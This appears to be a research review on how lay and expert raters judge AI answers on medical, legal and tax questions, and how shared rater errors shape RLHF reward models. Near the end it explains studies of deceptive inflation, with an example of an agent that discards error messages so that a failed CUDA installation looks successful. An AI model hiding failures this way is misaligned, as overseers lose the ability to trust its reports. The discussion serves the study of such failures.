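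Neither of these studies had lay graders, and nor did a larger test of accuracy in JAMA Network Open, which Futurism's *Bad Advice* describes. The researchers gave 21 models realistic symptoms to diagnose. Failure rates exceeded 80% when the symptoms fitted more than one condition, and were 40% in simpler cases that included examination findings and laboratory results. The models tended to settle on one answer too early, but the test does not show whether patients would have preferred a single firm diagnosis to a hedged one.

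### Choosing the better answer in dietetics and mental health

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked graders to compare two answers, as RLHF raters usually do. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer overall in their own field. Ten lay people per field, recruited online, and a GPT-4 judge did the same. The study had no reference answers, so it measured preference and not accuracy.

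The researchers ran the judge with an ordinary prompt and again with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. The table shows how often each group agreed with the judge.

| Judge's prompt | Dietitians | Lay graders, diet | Psychologists | Lay graders, mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Act as an expert | 68% | 76% | 64% | 76% |

With the ordinary prompt, the judge agreed with the lay graders more often than with the experts, by 16 percentage points in dietetics and 20 in mental health. Telling the judge to act as an expert roughly halved the gap in dietetics and reduced it to 12 points in mental health. The headline figures of 68% and 64% agreement with the experts come from this second prompt. The study's 2024 preprint already included the lay graders.

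The evidence that lay people and experts want different answers is weaker than the percentages suggest. Every figure in the table is a multiple of four, as it would be if each group had one collective verdict on each of 25 questions. If so, the lay graders agreed with the judge on 20 diet questions and the dietitians agreed with it on 16, a difference of four questions. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, which a difference of four or five questions out of 25 could not produce. The test presumably counted every grader's choice separately, but ten people's choices between the same two answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

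How often each group agreed with the judge is also weak evidence of how often the lay graders agreed with the experts. If the lay graders differed from the judge on 5 diet questions and the dietitians on 9, the two groups could have differed from each other on as few as 4 questions or as many as 14. They would be fairly similar graders if they differed on 4, but if they differed on 14, they would disagree on more than half the questions.

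The experts' written reasons are more informative. One dietitian objected to an answer about the ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes because it did not stress the dangers. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. The GPT-4 judge often overlooked such faults and praised answers for being detailed. The experts also cared about style, but they tended to want short, plain answers that a client could take in, and some worried that too much information would overwhelm an anxious reader. The experts and the judge therefore disagreed partly about how to talk to patients, and on that question a dietitian's preference is not simply a correction of a lay person's.

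Szymanski and colleagues had expected the GPT-4 judge to agree more with lay people than with experts, because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences. The result fits that explanation, but it would also fit if GPT-4 and lay readers rated detailed answers higher for unrelated reasons. The experiment cannot distinguish the two.

### Emotional support

In dietetics an expert can at least point to a false statement. Emotional support is harder to grade, because an answer can be kind and free of factual errors and still encourage someone in a mistaken view of their situation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this with replies from GPT-5.6 to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. They scored three behaviours:

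- **Soothe:** comforting the writer and treating the feelings as understandable.
- **Reframe:** offering another way to see the situation.
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the writer's account of what caused the problem or who behaved badly.

Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite. A reply can soothe by saying that this must have hurt, reframe by suggesting that the friend may have been exhausted, or endorse by agreeing that the friend was spiteful. The model answered each post three times: with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. According to two LLM judges, the friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default. They also judged that, compared with the default, the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite.

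The human graders scored a smaller set of replies. Two clinically trained people from a university counselling programme each scored 60 replies without knowing which version they were reading. Ninety-four American adults each rated the three replies to one post, so each of 90 replies received about three lay ratings. The lay raters used a simplified version of the experts' scoring guide and also rated how helpful and desirable each reply was.

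| Who is compared | Statistic | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay with lay | Intraclass correlation | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay mean with expert mean | Weighted kappa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.29 and 0.27 for the first two lay-with-lay figures.)

Weighted kappa suits scores on a scale because it counts small disagreements less than large ones. This version squares the distance, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. An intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in individual scores comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between graders or noise. The kind Chi and colleagues used is also lower when one grader is generally more generous. If one grader gives three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another gives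 them 2, 3 and 4, they rank the replies identically, but their intraclass correlation is 0.67 and their weighted kappa is 0.57.

When the same two graders score many replies, the two statistics give similar values, so the contrast between 0.80 and 0.27 is probably not an artefact of the formula. But the last row compares averages, and averaging cancels out some of the quirks of individual graders. For that reason, the 0.41 doesn't show that lay people judge endorsement as well as experts do, even though experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. Chi and colleagues give a similar warning about their LLM judges, which agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 and 0.65 on endorsement. The row does suggest that a few lay graders together pick up some of what the experts see, even though any two of them hardly agree.

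The experts' agreement on endorsement is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. For a firmer standard, the researchers looked only at cases where both experts had marked a form of endorsement as present. The majority of lay graders spotted 18 of these 30 cases, or 60%. When both experts marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Cases on which both experts agreed are probably more obvious, and the lay graders had a guide telling them what to look for, unlike raters who only have to pick the better reply. With just 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The detection rate for reframing was 67%, so endorsement may not be much harder to spot.

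The lay graders showed little preference among the three versions. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the default version 2.73 for helpfulness, the friend version 2.87 and the therapist version 2.78. The friend and therapist ratings were equivalent within a half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance. Desirability did not differ significantly either. The graders correctly guessed which version they were reading 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

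So lay people did not prefer the replies that endorsed more, and training a reward model on these ratings alone would do little to raise or lower its scores for endorsement. Chi and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a high score for endorsement does not show that a reply is wrong, since someone who complains of unfair treatment may be right. The personas also differed only moderately in endorsement, by about 0.3 standard deviations across the full set of replies, so endorsement could still affect preference even though the average ratings were similar. A more direct test would keep the persona fixed and have lay people compare a reply that endorses a doubtful accusation with one that comforts the writer just as warmly but questions the accusation.

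## Lay and expert judgements of legal and tax answers

Several of the medical studies showed the same answers to lay people and clinicians, but the two main studies of legal answers each used only one kind of grader, lay people in the UK and law professors in the United States. Both groups preferred the models' answers, and neither study checked the answers for accuracy. For tax, by contrast, there is plenty of evidence on how often models are right but very little on how lay people judge their answers.

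### Lay readers of legal advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 UK residents. They prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, and so did a UK lawyer who specialised in the field. One of the three lawyers co-wrote the paper. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by the model and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

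| Experiment | Participants | Source of the advice | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | 78 | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants did not know the source, they rated the model's advice significantly higher, and the second experiment replicated the result. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant. The gaps were small, half a point and a quarter of a point, and participants were fairly willing to act on either source's advice. The effect sizes, 0.55 and 0.37, are the average gap divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual gaps. If those individual gaps follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave the model the higher average.

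In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, a typical participant would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have suspected that they were reading a model's advice and preferred it anyway.

Schneiders and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice. The experiments therefore cannot show that people were wrong to prefer ChatGPT's advice, which may have been as good as the lawyers' or better. Two of the published examples suggest that the accuracy should be checked. In one, a driver has a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law" after getting stuck on a speed bump. ChatGPT accepted this name and explained the section as a ban on obstructing the road.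 The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose section 5 covers breaches of local traffic orders, such as a ban on waiting. At most one of them is right about the offence, and a reader would have to look up the statute to find out which.

The other example concerns a homeowner who wants a coloured metal fence that the council has refused. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on colour and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, ChatGPT's answer, like the confident home-sale answer, leaves out the rule that decides the case. The paper reports averages over all 18 questions, so it does not show which answer participants favoured in either example. But the researchers have published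 every answer and every rating, so other lawyers could grade the 36 answers and compare their grades with the participants' ratings.

One of the paper's two tentative explanations for the preference is that participants mistook difficult prose for good advice. On Lix, a readability formula that gives harder texts higher scores, the model's answers averaged 72 and the lawyers' 57. The model's answers were also shorter, at 124 words against 170, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, however, technical wording did not lead crowd workers to miss more errors, so difficulty alone may not be persuasive.

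The other explanation is hedging. Lawyers have a reputation and a licence to protect and can be sued for negligence, so they tend to set out both sides and avoid promising a result. Models often sound surer. This fits the dislike of hedges in preference data, but the difference between the two sets of answers is not clear-cut. When asked about a tenant's dog and a "no pets" clause, ChatGPT also wrote that the outcome depended on the details of the agreement, and it advised consulting a housing charity.

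A flaw in the materials may also have contributed to the difference. Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers began with words such as "As a lawyer", and the researchers removed these openings only for the third experiment. In the first two, some participants who did not know the source therefore read answers in which ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer. Three answers are unlikely to account for the whole difference, but they would push it in the observed direction.

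### Professors who preferred the models' answers

Law professors know the doctrine, so their preferences should be better evidence of quality than a lay reader's. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contracts professors from 14 US law schools who all teach from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions submitted by colleagues, spending no more than about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems also answered all 40: Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook. The researchers asked both systems to aim for about 90 words per answer, the average length of the professors' sample answers.

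The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. The models' answers beat the professors' answers 75.33% of the time on average. Each of the sixteen judges chose the models' answers at least 56% of the time. The best professor's answers roughly tied with the models', winning 51% of the time, and the weakest professor's answers won 3%.

Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average, 3.53% of the judges who saw a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

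These results may mean that the models' answers were better. The professors were experts judging their own subject, and they objected to the models' answers less than a third as often as to their colleagues'. Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style could explain the preference. They measured each answer's length, readability, confident tone, legal references and other features of wording, and estimated how often the models would win on those features alone. The models won more often than estimated. The researchers conclude that content probably accounts for part of the advantage, which seems fair, although a formula based on word counts will miss some of what makes prose persuasive.

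Alternatively, experts may also reward fluent writing when they judge short answers quickly. Length was the strongest predictor of a win. By the paper's estimates, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival would win about 65% of the time. Prose that was harder to read also did better, as it did with the lay readers in the UK. These are correlations, and a longer answer may win because it covers more. A confident tone had misled crowd workers but made no significant difference to the professors.

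In trial runs, a comparison took 45 seconds on average, about long enough to read two 90-word answers at an ordinary pace. A professor who has taught contracts for years can spot many errors at that speed without looking anything up, and the website grouped the pairs by question, so the professors did not have to consider a new question for every pair. But they had no reference answer, and the instructions asked them to weigh clarity and usefulness to the student along with doctrinal accuracy.

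Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than their common liking for the models required. Where two judges compared the same Gemini answer with the same professor's answer, they made the same choice about 65% of the time on hypothetical cases and on questions of doctrine, 68% on questions about a particular case or statute, and 77% on questions of policy. The paper sets these figures against the lowest agreement that is arithmetically possible given how often Gemini won, so the observed agreement could not have fallen below it. Chance agreement is a better yardstick, as it was for the physicians. Two judges who each picked Gemini at random 75.9% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs:

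0.759 × 0.759 + 0.241 × 0.241 ≈ 0.63

On this rough comparison, the professors agreed well above chance on policy but only slightly above chance on everything else. Even their agreement on policy could come from a shared taste in writing.

Another of the paper's checks has a similar weakness. Professors whose own answers won more often were no less inclined to prefer the models, which seems to rule out the possibility that only the best experts see the models' flaws. But these professors count as the best only because colleagues preferred their answers more often, and those colleagues may have been rewarding fluency.

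Both readings are probably true in part, and the existing answers could show how much each contributes. The professors who submitted the questions marked 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. Someone could grade the answers to those 24 against the casebook or a written rubric and check whether the professors chose the answers with higher grades. Until then, the study shows only that experts preferred a model's short answers to drafts that other experts wrote in three minutes, which is a narrower claim than its title might suggest. That preference is weak evidence of how either would compare with an answer that a professor had researched.

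It is also weak evidence about how well the professors would do as RLHF raters, who usually compare two answers written by models. Both answers are then fluent, so the rater has to find a difference in substance.

### Tax answers without lay graders

A search found no study in which tax preparers and lay people grade the same answers. The nearest research is about trust and reliance. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* describes a randomised experiment on how much people who prepare their own returns rely on an AI adviser compared with a certified public accountant. *Experts, Commercial Software, and the Internal Revenue Service*, by Reed, Wagner and colleagues, compares taxpayers' trust in human experts with their trust in tax software. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* reports a field experiment in which 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, received a website to help them appeal their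 property tax, and a random half also received a chatbot. People may trust and follow an adviser without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so these studies don't measure the gap between lay and expert graders.

Some evidence about taxpayers suggests where lay graders would look if they tried to check an answer. Cauble (2026) observes that taxpayers without expertise are unlikely to open the tax code or regulations. If they turn to the IRS, they are much more likely to use its informal publications, helpline or online questionnaire. For the home sale, two informal IRS pages were enough to make the wrong answer look official.

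### How often models get tax right

Models have improved quickly at computing tax returns. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested the best models of July 2025 on 51 test returns, with all the necessary information provided. None computed even a third of the returns correctly. They used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetical mistakes and misjudged eligibility.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested newer models on returns from the same benchmark, under the rules for 2025. The models first worked out each return directly, with and without web search. They then turned the IRS's forms and instructions into a program with one function for each box on a form. The table shows the share of returns with every box right.

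| Model | Direct answer | With web search | Program, first draft | Program, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

For the last column, each model ran its program on sample returns with known results and revised the code when the results were wrong. Accountants had written the final test returns separately, and the models did not see them while debugging. The researchers' own repair method, which rewrites only the functions that fail, also raised GPT-6's score to 100% but did worse than ordinary debugging for the two Claude models.

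These scores are strict, so a return that fails can still be mostly right. Answering directly without a search, GPT-6 filled in 83.2% of the boxes correctly, but only 38% of its returns were entirely correct. One version of the program by GPT-5.5, an older model, for the 2024 tax year got 91.4% of the boxes right but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because it miscoded the refund line. A lay grader who spot-checked a few boxes would probably have found nothing wrong.

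Passing every test does not prove a program correct either, since the test returns exercised only about 73% of the code's branches. Han and colleagues used a formal proof system to compare a sample of 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version, and proved 43 equivalent. Of the other seven, six contained errors by the model, and one exposed an error in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the IRS instructions specify $200,000.

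Real taxpayers do not arrive with all the necessary information. In *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab with 55 invented taxpayers, the model therefore has to ask a simulated taxpayer for some of the facts. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result on 81.8% of the returns, but no model got all the key fields right on more than the 64.0% that Claude Opus 5.5 managed. At least 17.8% of Fable's returns therefore had the right final result but a mistake in a key field. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses was about five times its average.

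Written answers to tax questions are harder to score than returns. On *TaxEval v2*, a test of more than 1,200 questions from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, the best model scored 80.38% as of September 2026. Vals AI has since archived that test. Its newer *Tax Agent Bench* has 193 research questions of the kind a corporate tax department handles, and models can search the web and look up statutes. Tax professionals listed an average of about 24 required points for each question and marked some as essential. An answer that misses an essential point scores zero. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.64%, but only 49.22% of its answers contained every required point.

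One published question from this benchmark asks how New York and California treat a tax credit that exceeds what a business partner owes. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on it, eleven of them because they omitted how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business. As with the home sale, a lay reader would be unlikely to notice the omission.

Length was a useful but unreliable guide to quality. The three most accurate models wrote the longest answers, averaging about 2,400 to 2,800 words. But two models that both averaged about 1,800 words scored 70.8% and 43.5%, and the experts' reference answers met every requirement in an average of 601 words. A rater who always chose the longer answer would often be right but would sometimes prefer a long incomplete answer to a short complete one.

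An LLM judge graded all of these answers, and Vals AI reports no score for human tax professionals on the same questions. The percentages therefore show how the models compare with one another and with the rubric, but not with accountants.

### What a program can check

These results differ because some tax questions require interpreting the law, while others mostly require following a form. Legislators write a statute in general terms, and regulations, official guidance and finally the forms make it more specific. By the time a rule has become a line on a form, the IRS has settled most questions of interpretation, leaving addition, comparisons and table lookups. Han and colleagues chose forms for this reason, though they note that forms carry less legal authority than the statute. A calculation in their data can take up to 30 steps, but each step has one right answer that a program can check.

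Before anyone can fill in the form, someone has to decide what the facts are and which rules apply to them. In the home-sale example, 18 ÷ 24 × 250,000 is a computation, and so is checking whether the new workplace is at least 50 miles farther away, once the rater knows the distance. Whether the job was the main reason for the sale is a judgement, and a difficult one if the owner was also getting divorced or had been trying to sell for a year. The calculation cannot correct a mistake in these decisions. If the owner wrongly concludes that no exclusion applies, the form will show tax due on 120,000 dollars even if the arithmetic is correct.

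Scores on Tax Agent Bench roughly follow this division. The best score was 87.97% on questions about numbers and calculations, but 71.08% on questions about disputes and precedent, which require deciding which rulings apply. Questions about forms and filings were almost as hard, at 73.18%, even though Vals AI classes them among the questions with a single answer that one can look up. This seems to be partly because an answer about filings has to mention every form the situation requires.

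Developers can therefore train models on the computable part of tax without raters, which leaves raters with the questions lay people are least able to judge. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) argues that a tax assistant should recognise when it is too uncertain to give guidance, and should show its steps so that taxpayers and auditors can check them. Such steps would help a rater find a faulty calculation, but they would not reveal an exception that the model left out.

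### Jurisdiction, changing rules and late errors

A doctor trained in one country can judge most medical answers from another, but legal and tax expertise is more specific to a jurisdiction. New York refunds the excess credit in the question about business partners, while California only lets the partner carry it forward for up to five years. An accountant who assumed that one state's rule applied in the other would mark a correct answer wrong. A developer who hires lawyers to rank answers therefore needs to match them to the jurisdiction, and often to the specialism, as Schneiders and colleagues did when they chose lawyers to write the advice.

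The right answer also changes over time. For the 2025 tax year, Congress raised the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000 for most filers, with a reduction for high earners. A rater who preferred the answer "$10,000" in 2024 was right, but the same ranking now favours an answer that is wrong for 2025. Outdated knowledge may be one reason web search raised GPT-6's score from 38% to 66%, although search can help in other ways. Rankings do not update themselves, so someone has to find and replace those that a new law has made wrong.

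Finally, mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time, or permanently. A taxpayer who claims too much may hear from the IRS, and remains responsible for the return even if a paid preparer signed it. RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that claiming too little is harder to notice, because someone who never learns of a deduction or exclusion does not know they have lost it. The homeowner who follows the confident answer would not know either, and without a complaint the developer is unlikely to find out that the rater chose wrongly.

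## How rater error enters the reward model

When a rater prefers the confident answer to the home-sale question, that choice becomes a training example for the reward model. The example records which answer the rater chose, but not whether the rater read Publication 523, guessed, or liked the tone.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each answer a score and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

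P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If d is 0, each answer wins half the time. If A leads by one point, it wins 73% of the time, and if it leads by two, 88%. The Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's experiment follow the same curve in smaller units, where about 174 Elo points equal one point of reward.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predicted the rater's choice:

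loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored the chosen answer two points below. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, which, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score for a given question changes none of the predictions, so a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is good.

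Now suppose that many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A. The average loss on that pair is

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

where P is the model's predicted chance that A wins. The slope of this loss with respect to d is P − p, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the raters' actual share. Solving for the score difference gives

d = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The difference between the scores a reward model learns for two answers is the log-odds of the raters' choice. If 80% of raters choose A, the model learns to score A about 1.39 points higher, whether they chose it because it was right or because it sounded sure.

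Lang and colleagues restate an earlier theorem. If raters see everything that matters and tend to choose the more valuable option in the way the formula assumes, their choice probabilities determine the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The mathematics of RLHF is therefore sound, but only if raters' choices follow value.

### What more data can and cannot fix

In practice, no developer has hundreds of votes on every pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public arena where people compare chatbots. The arena data had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. An answer in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to estimate the log-odds from features that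 answers share, such as tone and length.

The same paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way predicts the raters' probability of preferring each answer more and more accurately as the data grow. More data therefore brings the scores closer to the raters' opinions, and closer to the tax code only if the raters follow it.

Sun, Shen and Ton also give one set of assumptions about rater error that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater perceives an answer's true value plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the higher total. The differences in bias must be independent across comparisons and average zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a similar condition, that preferences are independent across pairs with no effects from individual annotators, and adds that real data often violate the model's assumptions.

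Suppose instead that every rater adds half a point for a confident tone, on top of the random variation. Raters then prefer a confident answer to an equally good cautious one 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score the confident one half a point higher. The formula still fits the choices perfectly, so a developer who tested how well the scores predicted new choices by the same raters would find nothing wrong.

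### The home sale as a conflict pair

The two home-sale answers form a conflict pair if raters find the confident answer more persuasive, since the hedged answer is the right one. Let v be the probability that a rater can check the answers, which takes enough knowledge, time and information to find the partial exclusion. A rater who can check picks the right answer. A rater who cannot check picks the persuasive answer with probability q. The right answer then wins with probability

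v + (1 − v)(1 − q) = 1 − q + vq

This is more than one half only if

v > (q − 0.5) ÷ q

| Unaided raters who pick the persuasive answer (q) | Raters who must be able to check (v) |
|---|---|
| 60% | more than 17% |
| 70% | more than 29% |
| 80% | more than 38% |
| 90% | more than 44% |
| 100% | more than 50% |

A fairly small number of competent raters can therefore outweigh a mild shared preference for the wrong answer. But suppose that 20% of raters can check and the rest pick the persuasive answer 70% of the time. The right answer wins with probability

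0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

and the reward model learns a score difference of

ln(0.44 ÷ 0.56) ≈ −0.24

It scores the right answer about a quarter of a point below the wrong one, even though a fifth of the raters knew better.

Nobody has measured v for tax questions. If the crowd workers and the researchers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment counted errors the same way, the crowd workers caught at most one in eleven of the wrong assertive answers, so 20% may be too high.

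When the same raters compare an agreement pair, in which the right answer is also the persuasive one, they pick the right answer 76% of the time, and it leads by 1.15 points. Suppose the reward model can detect both qualities and adds a fixed bonus for each. The two bonuses must add up to 1.15, and the accuracy bonus must be 0.24 smaller than the persuasiveness bonus, so accuracy is worth about 0.46 points and persuasiveness about 0.70. This reward model favours accuracy, but it rewards persuasiveness more. It would still pick the right answer 90% of the time if nine pairs in ten were agreement pairs.

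The calculation assumes that checking always works, which is optimistic for the home sale. Suppose that 60% of raters search, but only a third of them reach Publication 523. The others stop at the tax-tips page, conclude that the confident answer is right, and choose it. The 40% who don't search still pick it 70% of the time. The right answer now wins

0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32

or 32% of the comparisons, down from 44%. Just as many raters found the exception, but the incomplete searches made the others more certain of the wrong answer.

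### Random and shared error

Collecting more ratings is a common response to unreliable ones, and it works well when the errors are random. A rater who knows which of two answers is right but chooses at random 40% of the time is right 80% of the time, and a majority of five such raters is right 94% of the time.

The raters in the home-sale example each have a 44% chance of choosing the right answer. A majority of five is right with probability

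10 × 0.44³ × 0.56² + 5 × 0.44⁴ × 0.56 + 0.44⁵ ≈ 0.39

With 101 raters the figure falls to about 11%. The raters are independent in that they do not confer, but their errors tend in the same direction, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to err that way.

The size of the reward model's error also depends on how the developer uses the votes. If every vote enters the training data as a separate comparison, the learned difference stays at −0.24, and extra raters only make the estimate more precise. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict of each group of five, the difference grows to ln(0.39 ÷ 0.61), or about −0.45. Adding raters therefore reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an error the raters share, and taking majority verdicts makes that error larger.

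*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared random and predictable errors using models in place of raters. Each question in a science dataset was represented by numbers from inside a language model. A weak classifier, given only some of these numbers, labelled about 13,000 questions. A stronger classifier, given all the numbers, then trained on those labels and was hardly more accurate than the weak one, because it could reproduce the weak one's mistakes.

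For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set had the same error rate as the weak classifier's labels. The strong classifier trained on this set became substantially more accurate than its labels, because the random errors, unlike the weak classifier's, followed no pattern that it could learn.

In a related test, the researchers put all the wrong labels on the longest questions. Models learned this pattern much faster than they learned the errors of a real weak model. The tests used right-or-wrong labels, not preferences between answers, but a rater who favors a confident tone or longer answers leaves the same sort of pattern, because a reward model can detect both tone and length from the text.

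### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent does. In their examples, the agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The rater assigns a probability to each course of action that could have produced the log, and judges the log by the average value of those possibilities. If the developer then applies RLHF as though the rater had seen everything, the reward measures how good the work looks to the rater rather than its actual quality.

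In the paper, the overestimation error is the amount by which work looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Both are averages over everything a policy does, and neither can be negative. The paper defines the two failures by comparing the policy that RLHF favours with the policy that is actually best.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they would the best policy and it also looks better to them than the best policy does. Suppose an agent has to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and the installation may fail. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. A rater who sees no message about CUDA cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, a log with no error message looks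 better than one with an error, and the agent learns to hide errors.

Overjustification means wasting effort on making good work visible. Formally, raters underestimate an overjustifying policy less than they would the best policy, but it performs worse. Suppose an agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can request a detailed log, which the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater suspects that silence means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to produce the log anyway. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

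Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF favours a policy that is not the best and the best policy does not look best to the rater. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation error than the best policy, less underestimation error, or both.

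Suppose that in the home sale example the hedged answer is right and has a value of 1, while the confident answer is wrong and has a value of 0. The rater thinks the hedged answer has a 40% chance of being right and the confident one a 60% chance. A policy that switches from the hedged answer to the confident one increases overestimation from 0 to 0.6, which is deceptive inflation. It also reduces underestimation from 0.6 to 0, because it no longer gives the right answer that the rater undervalued. The switch therefore also meets the definition of overjustification, although the confident answer gives no justification. A more natural example of overjustification would be an answer that copies out the whole worksheet to convince a doubtful rater when the owner needed two sentences.

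The theorem is about missing information, but its mathematics depends only on what the rater believes. So it should also cover a rater who can see all the relevant material but doesn't understand it, as long as the rater's beliefs depend only on what they take in.

The standard formula treats the rater as someone who sees everything, which is part of the problem. A developer who knew what raters believe could sometimes do better. In the home-sale example, suppose the developer knew that unaided raters pick the persuasive answer 70% of the time. If that answer were right, the raters who could check would choose it too, and it would win at least 70% of the votes. It won only 56%, so it must be wrong, even though most raters chose it. But this inference requires many votes on the same pair and a reliable value of q, and the developer usually has neither.

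Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulations, each with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In some cases, several goals would have led the rater to make the same choices, so even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs cannot show which goal is the right one.

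### Whether accuracy can carry over from pairs raters can check

The calculations above assume that the reward model treats a conflict pair the way its raters did, but it might not. A reward model typically starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text about tax, probably more than its raters have read. Raters can check many other pairs, such as those about simple arithmetic or familiar facts, and on those pairs they tend to prefer the accurate answer. If the model already represents accuracy internally, training may teach it to score answers by accuracy, and it could then score tax answers correctly even where its raters could not. Burns and colleagues make a general version of this argument, suggesting that a weak supervisor only has to draw out knowledge a strong model already has, rather than teach it anything new.

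A reward model that predicts what raters will approve of matches their choices on every kind of pair. It therefore fits the data better than one that predicts accuracy, which doesn't match their choices where they were wrong. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited data, a model trained in the ordinary way on weak labels should imitate those labels perfectly. A reward model can learn to predict accuracy instead only if the data are limited, the raters' errors are hard to predict, or the developer leaves out the pairs that raters cannot check.

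Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions with correct answers, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Training on easy questions usually provided 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. If a model scored 50% without training and 60% after training on hard questions, for example, a score of 58% after training on easy ones would be 80% of the improvement. The percentage may fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough. Training on easy questions could even work better when the labels on hard ones had more errors.

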